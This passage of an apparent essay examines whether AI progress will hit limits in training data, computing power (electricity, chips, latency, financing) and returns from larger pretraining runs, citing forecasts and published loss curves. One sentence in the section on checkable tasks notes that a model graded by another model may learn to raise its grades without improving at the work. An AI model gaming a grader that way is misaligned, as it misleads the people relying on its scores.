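The second case is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages remain in the archives. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026 it found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It flagged only about 1% of pages from 2021, so false alarms can explain little of the increase. Developers can still train on the older archives, but they can no longer assume that the amount of human writing grows with the web.

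The reply to model collapse shows only that synthetic text need not ruin a model. Whether such text helps depends on how developers make it. One method is to reword human text so that a model trains on the same facts in different forms. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. After ten passes over the original text, the model answered about 24% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall. After one pass over ten rewordings, it answered about 29% correctly. Rewording improved recall more than repetition did, but it could not add facts that the original lacked.

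### Private messages, old books and other media

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens that search engines cannot reach. Adding all of this to the public web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using the data would also seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company could collect all of it because rival firms own different parts.

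Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Images and video are plentiful, but the forecasters counted an image or a second of video as only about 30 tokens and concluded that existing stocks were too small to prevent a shortage. Scientific instruments produce far more data. The paper cites a projection that genomic data would reach 2 to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. It is unclear how much a model would learn about language or reasoning from DNA sequences.

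Printed books are another source. The Chinese business site 钛媒体 reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. At 100,000 words each, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the estimated public stock. Because the books add so little text, companies probably buy them for the quality of the writing.

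AI companies also have a legal reason to buy and scan printed books. In June 2025 an American federal judge ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train models on them, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books. That is about $3,000 per book, far more than a used copy usually costs.

### Websites closed to crawlers

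Text can also become unavailable when site owners prohibit *crawlers*, the automatic programs AI companies use to collect web pages, as many owners now do. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* cites a finding by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, that owners closed 25% of high-quality sources to AI companies between 2023 and 2024.

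If a quarter of the stock disappeared, it would run out ln(1/0.75)/ln 2.4 years sooner, or about four months. The effect on the total is probably smaller, because most sites try to keep crawlers out with a text file that crawlers can ignore, and because companies still have the pages they collected earlier. The closures matter more for recent events and new subjects, because older archives don't cover them.

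Human writers may also stop contributing. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a website whose public answers were used to train chatbots. 爱范儿 reports that monthly questions fell below 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, because programmers began asking those chatbots instead. It also reports that the most skilled contributors were the most likely to leave.

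### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

A model can also generate its own training data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed, as long as there is a reliable way to check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned entirely from computer-generated geometry problems. For programming, a compiler and a set of tests can check the model's code. Developers now use this kind of reinforcement learning on a large scale, and it has become a major source of gains.

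In December 2023, long before any shortage of training data, *Will scaling work?* reported that almost all the researchers Patel had spoken to at large AI companies were confident they could get models to improve through self-play, though they would not explain how.

Unlike repetition or filtering, this method can keep growing, because developers can always generate more problems and make them harder. But it only works for problems whose answers a machine can check. No program can reliably tell whether a novel is moving, whether a negotiator judged the other side correctly or whether a new company has a good strategy. In medicine and public policy, outcomes eventually become known, but this may take years and the causes may remain unclear. Developers can use another model to grade such work, but the model being trained may then learn to get higher grades without getting better at the work.

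A separate difficulty is that practice on mathematics problems cannot teach a model facts about the world, such as what a town council decided last week or how a newly discovered disease progresses. Someone has to observe and record them. This is less of a problem in programming than in most fields, because a model can run the software and check the result, which may partly make up for the missing questions on Stack Overflow.

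Smaller languages are also more exposed to a shortage of training data. Even Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national training sets by 2028. If the usable stock of text has the same proportions, it contains only about 4 trillion Chinese tokens. Models transfer much of what they learn from one language to another, but they cannot learn about local idioms and institutions from English text that never mentions them.

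### The case for a shortfall before 2030

The strongest reason to expect a shortage this decade is that developers now use far more text per parameter than the 2024 forecast assumed. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train a small model on extra text. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter, compared with the 20 assumed in the forecast.

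The table applies the earlier formula, with different numbers in place of the 20, to Grok 4's compute and to two larger amounts.

| Training compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter | 670 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 410 trillion | 910 trillion | 2,400 trillion |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 580 trillion | 1,300 trillion | 3,300 trillion |

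At DeepSeek's ratio, a training run the size of Grok 4's would already need most of the 300 trillion tokens. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which some forecasters expect by 2030, would need about twice the full 300 trillion at the lowest ratio and eleven times at the highest. The 300 trillion figure already counts repeated use of the data, so training for four more epochs would not close the gap.

The weakness in this argument is that developers choose the ratio of training tokens to model size. A company short of text could train a larger model on fewer tokens, though it would cost more to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute. After that, the gains from larger models would level off, because a larger model cannot make up for everything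 missing from the text.

A shortage would therefore look more like rising costs than a sudden stop, but it could still matter a great deal. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years, and suggests that developers have mostly given them more and better data. If that is right, a fixed supply of data would remove one of the main sources of past progress. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models could learn more from the same data, and companies had little reason to pursue this until recently because new text was nearly free.

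### A limit on text or on learning

The argument for a shortage depends on training with public text written by humans, so it describes a limit on one method, not on learning in general. People learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than any large language model is trained on. A child who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard about 200 million by the age of 18. This shows that intelligence does not require trillions of words, although a language model may need more words than a child, who also learns from sight, touch and other people.

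The predicted date for running out of training data depends on current practices, including how strictly developers filter text, how often they repeat it and how many tokens they use per parameter. The 2022 forecast failed because filtering and repetition practices changed, much as the 1977 lithography forecast failed when factories learned to work with less depth of focus. The amount of public human text is a firmer limit, and the largest training runs could well reach it before 2030.

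There are many ways around the shortage, but some help more than others. Using private text and loosening filters would each delay it by a year or two. Learning from tasks whose answers can be checked already works at scale and can keep growing, so mathematics and programming are the abilities least likely to stall for lack of human text, while writing, judgement and knowledge of recent or obscure facts are the most likely. AI companies have a strong incentive to find other ways, since Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the companies were spending far less on data than on compute and could shift money from compute to data.

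Extra epochs, averaged models, diffusion, unfiltered archives, synthetic text and practice on checkable tasks all use more computing power to make up for a lack of new human writing. If computing power also stopped growing, most of these pathways would stall.

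## The claimed limits on computing power for AI training

Most ways of coping with a shortage of text use more computing power, and so far developers have increased their supply of it very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. People who doubt this can continue point to electricity, chip factories, communication delays, money and the length of a training run.

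### What training compute consists of

Training compute is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another. According to Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed they would have performed about 10²⁶ operations in that time. The run took 4 × 10²⁵, so utilisation was about 40%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for two Chinese developers whose chips exchange data more slowly.

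Epoch AI estimated how fast the other three factors have grown since 2018. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | about two-fifths |
| Training time | 1.53 times | about a third |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | about a quarter |

These rates multiply to about 3.6 rather than 5, partly because they cover a longer period and partly because developers disclose different details for different models. Utilisation may have risen by a factor of 1.1 a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models.

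No company has disclosed the compute used for the largest training run of 2026. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates it at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 2.6 times the published estimate for Grok 4. Nesov bases this figure mainly on the hardware available and suggests that the model was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### How long a run can usefully last

A developer who starts a long run commits to the algorithms and chips of the day. Starting later leaves less time but allows the use of better ones. Suppose a run must finish on a given date and lasts T years. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

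T × e^(−g × T)

This is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. So g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best duration is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in both rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

Exceeding this limit worsens results only gradually. By the same formula, a 12-month run achieves 94% of the best possible result and an 18-month run 70%. But the limit does remove longer training runs as a source of growth. Training times have risen 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

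If training runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in their compute would fall to 5/1.4, or about 3.6-fold. The longer record since 2018 suggests a lower figure, because chip numbers and speed together grew only 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this rate is close to the 2.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of Nvidia computing power. Once runs stop getting longer, their compute can grow faster than that stock only if each new run uses a larger share of it.

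OpenAI has room to give final training runs a larger share of its computing power. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for about 10% of its spending on research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Raising the share to 50% would make the final run five times larger, but that equals one year's growth at recent rates, and the company would have to give up many of the experiments that improve its algorithms.

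### Electricity

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, so the Llama 3.1 run needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run considered in the 2024 forecast would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as many. The forecasters expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

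American power stations have a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW, but it is hard to bring several gigawatts to one place on time. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that transmission lines took about ten years to complete, that new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and that transformers could take two years to arrive. Data centres have since lengthened the wait for gas turbines, an obvious way to avoid the grid.

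Spending more money can ease part of the power constraint. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, while H100s cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they use. The forecasters calculated that paying for all its own power stations and fuel would have added about 20% to a developer's hardware costs in 2024, and would add 40% by 2030. The percentage rises because chips' performance per dollar improves faster than their performance per watt, now that shrinking transistors no longer cuts their power use in proportion.

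By November 2026 the largest AI data centres were approaching a gigawatt, and one of that size took about two years to build. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to posts collected under the title *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expected a return to the trend.

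### Packaging, memory and factories

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. The 2024 forecasters assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to total about 100 million.

The supply of AI chips was limited mainly by *advanced packaging*, which joins a processor to stacks of *high-bandwidth memory*, and by the memory itself. Without such memory, a fast processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Silicon wafers were a smaller obstacle, since two million H100s would have used only about 5% of the annual capacity of the relevant process at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024, but memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. The forecasters expected the supply of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year.

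The supply of computing power, at least, has grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, about three times the total a year earlier. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, three years earlier than the forecast required. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, about as many as Nvidia was expected to ship in all of 2024.

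Part of this growth came from taking over existing capacity, and that cannot continue indefinitely. Building an advanced chip factory takes four or five years. Upgrading a factory takes about two, partly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview, the analyst Dylan Patel expects memory and processors to be the tightest constraints by 2030 and thinks American electricity will not be a problem. The 2024 forecast had ranked power as the tightest constraint.

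### Communication between chips

Developers divide training text into *batches*. The chips process a whole batch in parallel, but the model's parameters have to change before the next batch begins. Within a batch, the data also have to pass through the model's *layers*, or processing stages, one after another. A run therefore cannot be shorter than

minimum time = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

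The 2024 forecast estimated the delay from the time chips need to start a calculation and share its results. Each layer requires eight matrix multiplications per batch, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At 13.7 microseconds each, they take about 110 microseconds per layer, which the forecasters rounded up to 120.

They then calculated that the largest model that could finish training in nine months, with batches of 60 million tokens, would have 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 14 quadrillion tokens. That is about 233 million batches, which leaves a tenth of a second for each. At 120 microseconds per layer, that is enough time for about 850 layers. A larger model would need more layers and more batches, so it could not finish in time. Training the 700-trillion-parameter model would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

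Communication between servers is slower than within one, and the delay may reach 290 to 440 microseconds per layer. Larger batches would help up to a point, after which additional tokens barely improve each update. Allowing for the delay and the limit on useful batch size, Epoch AI put the latency limit at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Even the lower figure is about 2,300 times the estimate for the largest training run of 2026. Training compute would reach that figure around 2031 if it kept growing fivefold a year, and around 2035 if it grew 2.4-fold a year.

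Developers can also spread a run over several sites to use more than one electricity supply, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. Even with sites 11,000 kilometres apart, a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates, enough for roughly 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The forecasters allowed 110 milliseconds for each update, twice the roughly 55 milliseconds light takes to travel that far through optical fibre.

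The volume of data is a more immediate problem. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single 2024 network switch would take about 5 seconds each time and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibres, which cost little compared with the chips.

### Borrowing

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion.

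Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near future. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors then committed to lend almost all of it. About $34.5 billion was for Google-designed chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres with a combined 1.43 GW of power for computing equipment.

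Anthropic's suppliers made this possible. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. Google similarly backs the rent on the data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so the lenders' optimism looked reasonable.

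The case shows that money was available, but lending to one borrower whose revenue grew fivefold in a few months is weak evidence of what lenders would do in a downturn. The arrangement also concentrates risk in Broadcom, which would both lose a customer and owe money to that customer's lenders if Anthropic could not pay.

### Whether longer lead times will slow growth

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in training compute would slow even if no single resource ran out. Investors unsure of the returns prefer to expand in stages and see what each stage earns before paying for the next. Larger stages take longer to build.

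| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

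The same essay lists several weaknesses in its own argument. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the usual year or two, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also learn to judge a model's value before customers have used it.

So far, the slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, and that it committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's lenders also financed the next stage before the previous one had paid off. But chip factories have the longest lead times, so any slowdown they cause would come later. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

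That share was only 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, the share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if worldwide spending on chips and data centres more than doubled annually, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It also says slower growth would not be a "wall", because even constant spending would keep adding chips and each new generation would be better.

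### The 2024 forecast so far

The 2024 forecasters started from training runs of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that their size would quadruple each year. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, but did not predict that anyone would pay for it. The table compares their trend line with Nesov's estimates.

| Year | 2024 trend line (FLOP) | Nesov's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
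| 2026 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2031 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

If the 2026 estimate is right, training compute is ahead of the forecast, and growth of 3.5-fold a year would bring it to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The hardware for the next step largely exists. A site equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, running for nine months at 30% utilisation, could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, eight times the 2026 estimate. By the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to train more than 225 models the size of GPT-4 each month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each GPT-4, a single run using all of that capacity for nine months would total about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

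Nesov's figures imply growth of about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year from then until 2031, so he expects the 2030 target to be reached about a year late. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that slowdown means growth of 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has been improving 1.49-fold a year, so compute would grow at about the lower rate if spending stopped rising.

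### Getting more from each chip

Developers can also reduce the hardware they need, for example by using less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. This saving soon runs out, because 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching one, and models may stop learning properly well before that.

Gains from better algorithms are larger and have no such obvious limit. If algorithms keep making training three times as efficient each year, fivefold annual growth in compute has the effect of 15-fold growth. If compute grew only 2.4-fold a year, the combined effect would still be about sevenfold growth. However, developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress.

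The cost of running models has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on five tests of mathematics, science and games, described in Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026). In their best-known example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is much larger than the average rate, which would give about 47-fold over 18 months.

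An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a fall of 5 to 10 times a year and attributed about threefold of it to more efficient algorithms. Some estimates are much higher, including the one in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, but that one concerns the resources a developer needs to match what others have already achieved.

These prices are evidence that users can get the same answer with far less computing, so a chip shortage won't necessarily put existing abilities out of reach. They are weaker evidence that training needs less computing. A company can make a small model that is cheap to run by training it on the output of a large one, but someone still has to train the large one.

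### A lower growth rate or a ceiling

Training compute is far from its physical limits. Chips still use thousands of times the minimum energy for their operations, and the speed of light in fibre would allow training runs tens of thousands of times larger than today's. The nearer limits come from building time and cost. Practical changes could raise them, such as building another packaging plant, using a new network layout or paying more for electricity.

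That makes a fixed ceiling on training compute unlikely this decade, but it does not show that fivefold annual growth will continue. Such growth has depended on longer training runs and on a few companies taking a larger share of the world's chips, and neither trend can continue for long. A forecast that growth will fall to between two- and fourfold a year by about 2030 is therefore much safer than a forecast that it will stop. Over five years, fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by about 3,100, while 2.4-fold growth would multiply it by about 80.

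The number of ways around these limits makes them look easier to overcome than they are, because a way around one limit can leave others in place. Training at several sites reduces the electricity each site needs, but it takes just as many chips. Faster chips need the same packaging plants and memory as the chips they replace. Only better algorithms and lower numerical precision reduce the overall need for hardware.

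A legal cap on training compute could hold no matter how much money and electricity developers had. It would last as long as governments enforced it, as the American ban on supersonic flight over land has shown. Developers could still get more from the permitted compute by improving their algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend, along with shortages of chips or energy and a change in investor mood.

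Of these, investors' support could change fastest. A factory takes years to build, but investors can withdraw within weeks. Their willingness to fund a training run ten times larger depends on whether it would produce a noticeably better model.

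## The claimed end of returns from larger pretraining runs

In November 2024, several news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs no longer produced much better models. People have called this the "pretraining wall" ever since, but they use the phrase for three different claims:

- Loss has stopped falling, however much compute developers use.
- Loss still falls, but lower loss no longer makes models more capable.
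- Models still improve, but too little to justify the cost of a larger run.

A model with record low loss would disprove only the claim that loss has stopped falling. It could still be no more useful than the previous model, or too expensive for anyone to want.

### Diminishing returns in a scaling law

Researchers usually relate loss to training compute with a formula like this:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

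L is the loss and C is the training compute. Researchers fit the constants E, A and α to measurements. E is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows, and A × C^(−α) is the *reducible* part, which more compute can shrink.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the exponent α at about 0.05. Their formula left out the irreducible loss E, and later fits gave other exponents, so 0.05 is only an illustration. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

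| Increase in compute | Reducible loss removed |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 29% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

These returns are poor, but they get worse at a steady rate. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP removes the same 11% of the remaining reducible loss as going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹, but takes 100,000 times more compute. The formula has no value of C at which progress ends. If there were a wall, larger runs would start to finish with higher losses than the formula predicts.

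Developers can look for such a break by publishing a prediction before they train. The Marin project did this in 2026 for a model with 129 billion parameters and a training budget of 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project forecast a loss of 2.252 and that the finished model's loss was lower. This is good evidence for the method, but the run used 5,000 times less compute than Grok 4's, and a formula could fail at a scale where nobody has tested it.

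The floor E exists because text can't be fully predicted. After the words "my phone number is", even a perfect model could only guess the digits. E therefore depends on the text as well as on the kind of model. It is hard to estimate because a high floor that loss approaches quickly and a low floor that it approaches slowly can fit the same measurements almost equally well. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor in their 2022 formula, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 for compute. At that rate, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11%, because it is a share of a smaller quantity, the loss that remains after subtracting the floor.

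### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, a large model OpenAI was developing, had matched GPT-4 after about a fifth of its training, but that its final improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Some employees thought Orion was not reliably better than its predecessor at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic.

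The leaders of the field disagreed in public. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start a rival company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought scaling would probably continue, and Sundar Pichai of Google expected progress to get harder. None of them predicted a specific loss, score or date, so all of them could later claim to have been right.

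OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described it as a significant leap over all the company's earlier models, but Epoch AI estimated that it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because OpenAI had recently found that a dollar spent on training after pretraining, mainly on reasoning, improved a model more than a dollar spent on a larger base model. That later training was also easier to scale up on a small model, since each experiment finished sooner and cost less, and OpenAI was under time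 pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the decline in compute to be temporary, though some people took it as proof that larger runs had stopped working.

Both explanations fitted what outsiders could see in 2025. Choosing between them required knowing whether pretraining loss was still falling, but the companies kept those figures secret.

### Larger models and smaller runs in 2026

OpenAI's next full generation of models again relied partly on pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic also built larger models. Its recent Claude models, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, are Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

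Anthropic's figures suggest that much larger training runs did not produce these gains. McCandlish, now the company's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that were the most capable of their time. Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure also makes Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5 look high, although that model could be an exception.

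A larger model doesn't always need a larger training run. Training compute depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each one. Better algorithms and better training text reduce the compute further. Kaplan, who is also at Anthropic now, says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. The developer would still need vast amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

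### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's chief scientist ended the secrecy about loss on 22 November 2026 with the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that loss could help companies agree on shared safety limits, and that this outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. The post gives the *log-perplexity*, another name for loss, of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased one. All of them predicted the same text, taken from OpenAI's codebase and kept out of their training.

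The table combines these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges results from many benchmarks into one number. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are approximate.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
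| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40% (e^(−0.91)). At 0.732 the typical probability is about 48%.

The curve is nearly flat for three years and then drops. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and dates the renewed progress to GPT-5.3.

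GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model of its time, meaning it predicted text better than its predecessors, even though people cited it as proof that returns from larger pretraining runs had ended. The curve was flat around it mainly because OpenAI kept releasing models whose pretraining was about as good as GPT-4's.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it as a response in kind to Pachocki's. These are some of the Anthropic curve's values, as 机器之心 reports them.

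| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

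Both companies' loss curves have a flat stretch around 2024 and fall clearly in 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company tests on its own text and in its own units. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore don't mean that its models predict better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's curve as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and had only become "boring" compared with reinforcement learning. That seems right in that lower loss was still possible, as GPT-4.5 had shown. But Raschka would also like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, and the argument about larger runs needs that plot, because a curve plotted against time cannot separate the effect of more compute from the effects of better algorithms and text.

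Better algorithms might explain much of the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.732. If α is 0.05 and there is no floor, that fall would take (0.904/0.732)²⁰, or about 70, times as much compute with unchanged algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would supply a factor of about 16 in the two and a half years between the two models, leaving a factor of four or five for larger runs. The exponent comes from experiments on other text, so the result could easily be wrong by a large factor.

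### How far loss can be trusted

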